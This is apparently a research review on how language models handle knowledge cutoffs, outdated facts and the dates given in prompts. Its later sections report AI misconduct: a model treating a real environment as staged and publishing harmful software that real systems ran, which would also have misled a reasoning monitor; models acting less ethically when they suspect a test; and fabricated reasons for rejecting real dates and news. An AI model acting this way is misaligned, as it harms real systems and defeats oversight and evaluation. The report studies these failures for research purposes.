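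To leave out cases where the model hadn't learned about the newer holder, they required that person's name to have a typical probability of at least 5% per token after the dated question. Between 28% and 66% of cases passed, depending on the model. The table shows how many of these were conflicts. It also shows how often two additions to the plain question restored the newer name: a date prefix ("In [date]: ...") and an instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact.

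| Model | Conflicts | Restored by date prefix | Restored by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.1% | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.1% | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 8.5% | 79.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 80.5% | 19.3% |

The instruction probably does worse because it doesn't indicate what year it is. A model with no estimate of the present date, or a wrong one, can make little use of the word "current".

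The test of the date prefix covered only conflicts, which are by definition cases where a date in the question favoured the newer name. A very similar hint had therefore already worked in every case tested. The result shows that the effect mostly survives a change of wording, but not that a date would correct 61% to 81% of all outdated answers.

Conflicts are also a small part of the problem in these models. After the plain question, the models gave the older name a higher probability than the newer one in 53% to 54% of all 8,746 cases. For Llama 3.1 that is about 4,700 cases, of which 596 were conflicts. In the rest, the model either showed too little sign of knowing the newer holder or preferred the older one even when given the date. For the smallest model, conflicts made up about 2% of the cases where the older name was ahead. These models are small, and larger ones know more of the newer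 facts, so conflicts could account for a larger share of their errors.

The evidence that repetition causes the conflicts is indirect, since Hossain and colleagues didn't examine the training data. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, which fits the explanation fairly well. Someone who took over in 2012 has had years to be mentioned as often as their predecessor, and the model may not have learned about someone who took over just before its cutoff. Llama 3.1, which has a later cutoff than the others, still had many conflicts for changes between 2022 and 2024.

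The facts in conflict also differed from model to model. Of the 1,287 cases that at least one model got wrong in this way, only six were common to all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193, while the two Qwen models shared 38 despite having the same design and training data. So there is no fixed list of confusing facts for a developer to correct.

Changing the activations gives more direct evidence that the newer fact is available. Copying the activations at the last token from the dated question into the plain one, at the best layer, made the newer name more probable than the older one in 72% to 85% of conflicts. Adding a single direction to the activations did so in 29% to 62%, compared with 18% to 31% for a random direction of the same size. These figures compare only the probabilities of the two names. When the base models wrote freely, they often didn't name anyone, and none of the interventions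 reliably produced the newer name.

### Detecting outdated answers from activations

If a model's activations showed that an answer was out of date, the surrounding software could run a search or add a warning. Elbadry and colleagues looked for such a signal in six fine-tuned models with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. They asked the models 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and company owners, and checked the answers against an April 2026 copy of Wikidata.

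They sorted the answers into five knowledge states. If the fact hasn't changed since the model's cutoff, the answer is either right ("stable-correct") or names a past holder ("anachronism"), as when Llama 2 named Toshiba as the 2020 owner of the computer maker Dynabook, which by then belonged to Sharp. If the fact has changed, the answer is "obsolete-current" (their example is Wolf), "stale recall" (Tuchel) or "confabulation" (Bilić).

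Researchers trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that it scores a changed fact higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Questions about changed facts usually mention a recent year, so a probe could score well from the year alone. To prevent this, the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff. The probe still scored between 0.83 and 0.95, while existing methods for detecting false or uncertain answers averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. Another probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 or more.

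A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is current, because the model is still recalling something when it gives an old answer. A filter that flagged answers with high entropy, where the model spread its probability over many possible tokens, missed 55% of stale recalls on average. In about 31% of stale recalls, the model was more confident than it was in a typical correct answer.

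A probe can detect changes that happened after the model's training, even though the model has no information about them. The probe presumably relies on signs that a fact was likely to change, such as how long football coaches usually stay in the job or a governor being near the end of a final term. Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe reads the particular model's state, because the same question produced a higher score in the model with the earlier cutoff at least 97.5% of the time. But each model had its own probe, which could have learned how the year in a question relates to that model's cutoff, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the scores on questions from after the cutoff.

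The probe also misses the conflicts that a date could resolve. It gives anachronisms low scores, as it does correct answers, because the underlying facts haven't changed since the cutoff. Hossain and colleagues trained a separate detector for conflicts, but it scored between 0.47 and 0.66, close to chance. Developers can detect many answers that have gone out of date since training, but nobody has shown a reliable way to detect that a model is overlooking a newer fact it has learned.

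The signal has little effect on the models' answers. Removing it from Llama 2's activations changed none of 300 answers, and removing it from two other models changed fewer than 10%. A provider with access to the activations could still use the probe to decide when to search, but a customer who sees only the text can't.

### Medical guidelines

Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions for TempoMed-Bench, using differences between successive versions of medical guidelines (*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, 2026). One set of Korean obesity guidelines, for example, changed between 2018 and 2024 as new drugs became available. Each question had a current answer, an outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know".

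| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong answers | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

The remaining answers were invalid. When GPT-5 chose a wrong treatment, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time, although there were two other wrong options. Most of its mistakes therefore seem to come from old guidelines rather than a general lack of medical knowledge. These mistakes are serious because advice that was once standard may look plausible even to a doctor.

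Accuracy fell steadily as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because older guidelines have had more time to collect citations, which is again an explanation based on repetition.

But models don't always give the older fact. On questions about an earlier edition of a guideline, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of what it was for the latest edition. GPT-5 also often endorsed the newer recommendation when asked about years before it existed. This may be because a new guideline restates the whole subject and later papers cite it instead of the old one, whereas the thousands of pages about a former office-holder remain after a successor takes over.

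### A reform that changed thousands of addresses

On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced its 10,035 wards, the smallest local units, with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used this reform to test 67 models, including several released in the second half of 2026. Each question gave a ward's old address and asked which province the ward belongs to. A model counted as knowing about the reform if it named the new province for at least half of the affected wards in questions that mentioned the reform.

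Only 20 models passed. When asked the plain question, 14 of them gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding "As of [month and year]" raised that share to 100% for some models. It also cut the share of answers giving only the old province to 19% or less for all but two of the 20, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (54%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (62%).

This is better evidence than the office-holder study that conflicts matter in practice, because the researchers tested models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 and scored their written answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did better than most, giving only the new province in about half of their answers to the plain question. Fable 5.1 usually gave the old province and then mentioned the change. That is much safer than giving the old province alone, but software that reads only the first name would miss the change.

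A question that names an abolished district may reasonably get the old province as its answer, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about the wards by their new names, with no district. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, so the wording of the question had partly caused their earlier answers. DeepSeek still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had existed before the reform, which the wording can't explain.

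Models that knew about the reform didn't always know its details. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer could name the new province for 68% to 84% of the affected wards, but could name the new ward for at most 4% of those that had been renamed. For the same address, these models therefore had conflicting information about the province but were simply missing the new ward name.

### Software libraries and voting rules

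Coding models have the same problem when developers change a library, a collection of ready-made functions that other programs use. In 2023, the developers of pandas, a popular Python library, removed the "append" function for tables, which tutorials had taught for years. A model that learned from those tutorials could easily suggest it for a new program. This may help explain why models in Cipollone and colleagues' tests did worse on newer versions of changing functions, even when those versions came out before the models' cutoff.

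Some evidence also suggests a conflict between old and new technical facts. Phan and Nguyen describe evolveQA, an earlier test based on updates from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Models often chose the current answer from a list but wrote an outdated one when they had to answer freely. A program that calls a missing function usually fails as soon as someone runs it, and an agent that can run code may then correct the mistake. An old method that still works but is insecure is more dangerous, because the program runs without an error.

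A chatbot can give a wrong voting deadline with no sign that it is wrong. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots with questions that people often type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics given in October were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

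NPR reported the results on 2 November. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had described another study, which found that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That figure isn't directly comparable to the nonprofit's results, since an incomplete answer may contain no error.

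These results don't show how many of the errors came from old knowledge, because the 13.9% combines outdated answers with other mistakes, such as giving the rules of the wrong state. Memory is also only part of the explanation, because the chatbots cited about ten sources per answer across the whole study. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines and ballot procedures change with every election cycle. A page from 2024 can therefore match a voter's question very well but give the wrong date, so a chatbot may still give an outdated answer after searching.

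### Dates, search and further training

Putting a date in the question is easy and often works well when the model has learned the newer fact, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. It can also introduce new errors. In the Vietnamese test, adding a date led Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to place wards in a neighbouring province when their province hadn't changed, which lowered the models' accuracy on those wards by 18 to 21 points.

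Putting the date elsewhere in the prompt is less dependable than putting it in the question. With reasoning off, ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers when the system prompt included today's date. Five of six models never called a clock tool unless instructed to, and when they received the date from the tool or an earlier message, 69% to 99% of answers still gave only the old province. For a company that handles addresses, adding "as of [date]" to each question is probably the best of these options, provided the company also checks places that haven't changed.

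Search can supply facts from after the cutoff, and it works well if the results are current and agree with one another. Given only a passage from after the reform, small models with no knowledge of it answered 71% to 98% of Phan and Nguyen's questions correctly. When a passage from before the reform was added, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated. Labelling each passage with its date reduced that share by at most four percentage points. Given the same mix of old and new passages, five models with prior knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time. These models were also larger or came from other providers, so it isn't clear that their prior knowledge explains the lower rate.

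Search can make a model's answers less accurate. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked five models questions about the present and gave them passages with outdated facts, such as the name of a former office-holder. Accuracy fell by an average of 18 points compared with no passage. It fell by 48 points when the question was about the past and the passage described the present.

Medical search tools gave mixed results too. In Guan and colleagues' comparison, one tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure, the agent had found the right guideline, but other search results conflicted with it. The largest gain, 14 points, came on questions about earlier editions. A medical search tool should therefore probably identify which guideline replaced which, rather than return every relevant page and leave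 the model to choose. A model may also find the right answer but reject it because it treats the date as wrong.

Further training can correct both problems, by adding new facts or by making the model more likely to use the newest ones it has. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better than prompting for getting Llama 2 to use its knowledge of 2021 or 2022. Fine-tuning towards 2010 also made the model up to 2.8 times as accurate for that year. So the training seems to teach the model to prefer a particular year rather than to use the latest fact it has, and a model tuned to 2022 would need tuning again after it learned about 2023.

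Another version of the model was trained to state the year of its latest knowledge on the question before answering. It was slightly less accurate for the target year but more accurate across earlier years. Stating the year could also help readers, because someone who sees "2021" with an answer has a reason to check it.

Editing individual facts is harder to recommend for large changes. The Vietnamese reform alone produced 10,566 links between old and new wards. Learning the new provinces didn't teach models the rest of the reform, so an editor would have to change each link and then check that the unaffected wards had stayed the same.

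### Benchmarks that reward old answers

Developers could miss an improvement from any of these remedies if their test is out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses a point. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared five popular benchmarks with answers they found online in July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change, they judged 24% to 64% of the stored answers to be out of date. The eight models they tested gave the current answer and lost the point for it on 8% to 24% of these questions.

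The highest figure, 64%, is hard to believe because it would mean that nearly two-thirds of the answers in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, had flipped in about six years. The researchers' check found their search method right about 90% of the time, so some of the supposed changes are errors. The problem is real, but these errors make its size uncertain.

BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and these passages have become outdated along with the answers. Without the passage, Qwen2.5 7B matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than it matched the benchmark's answers. With the passage, it matched the benchmark's answers 12.2 points more often than current facts. The old passages led the model to give old answers, which the benchmark counted as correct. A developer who relied on this score would favor systems that follow outdated passages.

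This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to test reading, because the model should then answer from the passage, but it misleads people who treat the score as a measure of whether the model's facts are true today. A simple fix is to store a date with each answer and include it in the question. Phan and Nguyen tie their answers to 1 July 2025 for this reason. By September 2026, three of the provinces had become centrally run cities, and four of the test's 7,995 questions had answers that were correct only as of the original date.

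## When a model doubts the date it is given

Putting today's date in the prompt can correct an outdated answer only if the model accepts the date. Some models say they don't believe the date and explain it as an error, fiction or a test. Their doubt is usually mistaken, because people use models long after the training data ends. It also matters for safety, since a model that treats its surroundings as fiction may act less carefully.

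### Gemini's disbelief that it was 2025 or 2026

The best-known case involves Google's Gemini 3. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried the model on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. It refused to accept that it was 2025, as Digital Watch reported in *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. According to an article on BusinessGhana, Karpathy showed the model news articles, images and search results from 2025, but Gemini replied that he was trying to trick it and listed supposed "dead giveaways" that the images were fakes. He then realised he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini found the same headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

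Without search, Gemini couldn't check the date, and a user can easily fake a screenshot, so it could reasonably have replied that it couldn't verify the year. The false details about the images are harder to excuse, because the model invented them to support a conclusion it had already reached.

Gemini 2.5 had shown similar doubt in April 2025. A user of Google's developer forum reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model's reasoning described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's machine. When the user questioned this, Gemini apologised, then said that 3 April 2025 was about a year away.

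A model may still doubt the date after searching. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) collected examples of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning from February 2026, when the model could search. Asked who leads the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning included the claim that the 2026 dates in the search results suggested satire or an alternate reality. Asked which language models were the most advanced, it treated GPT-5.2 as speculation. On a question about the vice president hosting a show from the White House, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it, and it cited the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence.

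Kaufman says that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so its doubt usually wasted only time and tokens. The harm may be greater when a model doesn't search. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another forum user describes a coding agent that offered to add references to a website, but every link led to a missing page. The agent then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. Models also invent links for other reasons, so doubt about the date may not have been the cause.

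### Denials of recent events

A model can also deny a recent event without mentioning the date. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and Wired asked several chatbots about it within hours. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus quotes a Wired editor's account that ChatGPT blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity also denied the capture but mentioned that its information ran to late 2025. Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question better.

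Wired called these answers expected behaviour because the ChatGPT model had a cutoff of September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review disagreed. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference was probably whether the model decided to search.

This explains why the model lacked the information, but not why it flatly denied the report. A model has no memory of an event after its cutoff whether or not the event happened, so the lack of a memory isn't evidence either way. If anything, a question that takes an invasion for granted is weak evidence that one happened. Without search, the model should have said it couldn't confirm the report.

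### Why a model should expect a late date

The argument for accepting a date well past the cutoff rests on four premises:

1. Developers release models months after the training data ends.
2. People go on using a model for a year or more.
3. Training data covers its last few months thinly, so a model's memories seem to stop earlier than the data does.
4. Every year brings some events that would have seemed unlikely the year before.

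The real date will therefore usually be many months later than anything well covered in the model's training data, and real news will often differ from what the model would predict.

The table shows how long after the knowledge cutoff some developers released their models. Where a developer gives only the month of the cutoff, the count starts at the end of that month. The dates come from Pęzik and colleagues and from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), except for Gemini 3 Pro, whose cutoff comes from Google and whose release date comes from the Karpathy story.

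| Model | Stated cutoff | Release date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Aug 2023 | 4 Mar 2024 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Jan 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 Dec 2025 | 23 Apr 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jan 2026 | 9 Jun 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 16 |

Suppose a model's data ends in January 2025, its developer releases it six months later, and people use it at a steady rate for the next 18 months. Each month from August 2025 to January 2027 then has a 1/18 chance of being the month of use. With no date in the prompt, the model should assign a probability of about 28% to 2025, 67% to 2026 and 6% to 2027. Its best single estimate would be spring 2026, 15 months after its cutoff. Fine-tuned models instead tend to output a year close to the end of their training data.

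Now suppose that the prompt gives a date in February 2026. The model has to weigh two possibilities, that the date is real and that it is false, perhaps because the conversation is a test or a story. By Bayes' theorem,

P(real | date) = P(real) × P(date | real) / [P(real) × P(date | real) + P(false) × P(date | false)]

Assume that 90% of the dates in prompts are real and that the false ones are spread evenly over ten years, or 120 months. Then

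P(real | date) = (0.9 × 1/18) / (0.9 × 1/18 + 0.1 × 1/120) ≈ 0.98

So seeing this date should make the model more confident that it is real, because real dates fall in that month far more often than false ones. The next table uses different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Probability that the date is real, before seeing it | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 98% |
| Half of all dates in prompts are false | 50% | 87% |
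| Half are false, and all the false ones fall in the two years after the cutoff | 50% | 57% |
| As in the first row, but the model gives real use in that month a probability of only 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 10% |

The last row is a guess at what goes wrong in Gemini's reasoning. A model that assumes the present is close to the end of its training data will treat the real date as almost impossible, and so favor nearly any other explanation. In the other rows, the date never lowers the model's confidence. It would do so only if that month accounted for a larger share of tests and stories than of real use.

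A 10% share for false dates may be too low, because developers put models through many artificial situations in training and in tests before release. The table therefore also includes 50%. But developers run most pre-release tests within a few months of the cutoff, so a date a year after the cutoff makes such a test less likely, unless the evaluator has deliberately set the date forward.

A model that has missed a year of news should expect it to include at least one event that the model would have considered implausible. If 200 surprising events each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

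### What would justify suspicion

Some evidence does count against a date:

- The date is earlier than events the model remembers well.
- The date is far beyond any plausible period of use, such as 2060.
- Two sources in the prompt give different dates.
- The details don't fit. For instance, a document calls 12 February 2026 a Monday when it was a Thursday, or a search tool returns nothing from the preceding year.

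Some models already react to odd dates. Zahran and colleagues found refusals or questions about the date in 11% to 52% of answers when they used the dates that hurt accuracy most.

Even good evidence that the date is false isn't good evidence that the model is being tested, because a false date can have other causes. A computer's clock may be wrong, a user may want to explore a hypothetical, or the chat template may insert an old default date, as Llama 3.1's does.

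How a model should act also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the situation is real. Suppose that treating a real situation as fiction does harm H, and that treating fiction as real costs c, perhaps a lower score on a test. The model should act as if the situation is real whenever

p > c / (c + H)

If H is a thousand times c, the threshold is about 0.1%, so even a model that assigns only a 10% chance to its date being real should still behave as though its actions have consequences.

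### Where Gemini's doubt comes from

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), an experiment on the origin of date doubt. The researchers used 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. A judge model counted how often the answer or reasoning expressed doubt that the year was 2026.

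Researchers compared Gemini 3 Flash, which doubted the date it was given, with Olmo 3, an open model that didn't. They took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained and fine-tuned copies of it on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data, each time with answers from a different source, or "teacher". Answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro led to date doubt. The original Olmo answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, did not, and neither did answers from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

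Only the answers differed between these runs, so the doubt must come largely from them. Gemini's old training data can't be enough to cause the doubt, because every copy had the same pre-training. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, doubt about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

They then looked for the answers responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date.

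| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes |

Replacing about 7% of the answers removed the trait, but deleting the same 7% had almost no effect, which suggests that the bad examples were not the only source of the behaviour. A plausible explanation is that deletion leaves the model with no examples of how to treat a date, so it extrapolates from the rest of Gemini's answers. Replacement gives it hundreds of examples of handling dates normally.

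The researchers aren't sure what the remaining answers pass on. The answers may contain mild doubt that the filter missed, or they may suggest a general character that includes doubting the date. The team also swapped the answers to 2,327 prompts where either model mentioned that it might be in a simulation. This affected date doubt no more than expected from the number of answers swapped, which suggests that the doubt isn't simply a by-product of talk about simulations.

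Developers should write good answers to questions involving dates rather than filter out bad ones. They should also be careful when using an older model's answers to train a newer one, because the doubt can pass from one to the other, and later training may not remove it. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared two released Gemini models with versions that had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and found them very similar on safety tests. The team warns against assuming that this holds for other companies' models.

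The date experiment was reported in an informal research update and used only one student model, so its explanation is less certain than its main result. Models other than Gemini also doubt the date. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post quickly tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and two of Google's open Gemma models. The Gemma models expressed disbelief about the date, but not much more than Qwen did. The reader published no figures, and Gemma may behave differently from Gemini, but this rough check suggests that the trait could arise in other companies' models too.

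### How a date can reveal a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Conflicting dates can contribute to this belief if the scenario gives one date and the provider adds a different one.

Andon Labs tests agents in simulated businesses. Its *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* reports that OpenAI's interface gives GPT-5 the current date, which no other provider did at the time. In one trace, GPT-5-mini noted that the scenario's date was 10 August 2026 while its system date was 17 September 2025. It planned to point out the conflict and ask whether to simulate the later date. In another, it wrote that "the simulation seems simplified" and then discussed how the simulation's suppliers and daily fees worked.

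The traces show that the model noticed the mismatch, but not that it ran the business differently as a result or that it would have found the scenario convincing if the dates had matched. Andon Labs asked OpenAI for a setting to override the date. An OpenAI employee was sympathetic, but later said that the setting wouldn't come soon.

Newer models may handle the conflict better. In February 2026, a developer described a small test in the OpenAI forum post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The system prompt told each model to behave as though it were 6 February. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5-mini gave 12 February and reported high confidence. GPT-5.2 may have followed the instruction without believing the date, since "behave as though" is an instruction to pretend.

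The date is also only one of many clues that a model is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test. It flagged 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests and 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT use. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found a smaller difference with a more varied set of 746 transcripts. The 12 models they evaluated separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each closed model family, the newest model did best. Fixing the date may therefore remove an obvious clue but still leave the test unconvincing.

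### What models do when they suspect a test

OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Some of the evidence comes from steering experiments in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activations associated with being tested. According to notes on Anthropic's system cards, which appear alongside *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, misaligned behaviour in automated audits then rose from 8% to 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 2.5% to 3.2% for Opus 4.7 and from 1.6% to 2.2% for Mythos Preview. Steering can have side effects, so some of the large increase for Opus 4.6 may not be due to lower awareness.

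*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. The paper also cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Google DeepMind studied Gemini in three sets of scenarios that tempted it to cheat, falsify data or blackmail someone. When Gemini's reasoning clearly treated a scenario as contrived, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. Its behaviour depended more on what it thought the scenario was for than on whether it thought the scenario was contrived.

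| How Gemini described the scene | Unethical actions compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to manipulate it | Fewer |
| A safety test | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

These are correlations, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence that the interpretation caused the behaviour. But the pattern makes sense, since lying in a game is often acceptable. The pattern is relevant to date doubt because Gemini, in its reasoning about 2026, variously described the present as a simulation, a fictional setting and a test. We can't assume that doubting the date will make a model behave better.

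### What evaluators can do about the date

| Option | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use today's date | It agrees with any date the provider adds | The prompt changes daily, so later runs aren't exact repeats |
| Fix one date | Every model receives the same text | It may conflict with the provider's date, and newer models will eventually know about later events |
| Move every date in the scenario to match the day of the run | The dates agree with one another | Weekdays, holidays and references to real news may no longer fit |
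| Say openly that the scenario is simulated | The model has no false date to discover | The result may not apply to real use |
| Replay real conversations | The requests are realistic | The data is private, and the conversations contain old dates |

Andon Labs chose a fixed future date instead of today's date because it wanted to run the same test on later models. This postpones the problem of newer models knowing too much, but the fixed date will conflict with the real one if the provider adds it. For most scenarios without real news, moving all the dates together seems the best compromise.

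Assuring a model that it is talking to real users doesn't reliably convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given this assurance in a system prompt still classified their situation as a test 15% to 55% of the time. Text in the style of AI researchers raised the rate by 13% to 27%.

Replaying real conversations is more promising. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the results were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. The method also predicted how often most kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, usually within a factor of two to five. But it can miss rare failures, since a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million.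 If a provider inserts today's date into a conversation from several months earlier, the replay could also contain the same sort of conflict that GPT-5-mini noticed.

Evaluators can also measure how much of a problem test awareness remains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The report notes that a model may still be aware of a test when it doesn't mention it. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

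Researchers with access to a model's activations can look directly for awareness of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned being tested.

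System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, tend to cover evaluation awareness in general rather than doubts about the date. According to the notes on Anthropic's cards, those for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contain little about evaluation awareness. This is unfortunate for Gemini, whose doubts about the date are so well documented. Developers could easily add a measure like Google DeepMind's 800 prompts to each release.

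### Whether constant suspicion is harmless

A model's doubt about the date is arguably harmless, or even useful. A model that always suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well at all times, and a sceptical model may be harder to manipulate with invented emergencies.

The argument about good behaviour works only if the model thinks the test is about safety, but Gemini often thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a role. A model can sensibly doubt a stranger's claims and still accept an ordinary date from the operator. Misplaced doubt can also harm users. Columbia Journalism Review points out that a confident denial of real news may persuade people that somebody has misled them.

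The most serious case comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A configuration error gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test in which its prompt said it had none. The model published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it had correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the system clock showed 2026.

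Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed that their targets were simulated. It revised this view in September 2026. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

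So the date may have been an excuse rather than a cause, and a model with a better sense of the present might have found another excuse. But the excuse would also have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. The monitor would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

*Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that a model can be misaligned even if it sincerely believes that its targets are simulated. An honest mistake is different from a consistent tendency to form unreasonable beliefs that lead to serious harm. This seems right. Beliefs about the date are a good test of it, because a model needs to know only its cutoff and roughly how long people use models to see that a later year is unremarkable.

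In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. In one simulated reconstruction, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the result can't show how often they would judge a real system to be simulated.

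## How the date in the prompt changes behaviour

A model can accept the date in its prompt and still respond to it in unwanted ways. Its behaviour can depend on the date in three ways:

- Proper dependence means that the right answer depends on the date. A model should give a different number next year when someone asks how old a building is.
- Incidental dependence means that the date affects the output only because almost any change of wording does. A model might solve an algebra problem with Monday's date in the prompt and fail with Tuesday's.
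- Trained dependence means that the model has learned to act differently in different years, for example by writing safe code in one year and unsafe code in the next.

It helps to know which kind is present, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Deleting the date from the prompt removes incidental dependence, but the model then cannot work out the building's age.

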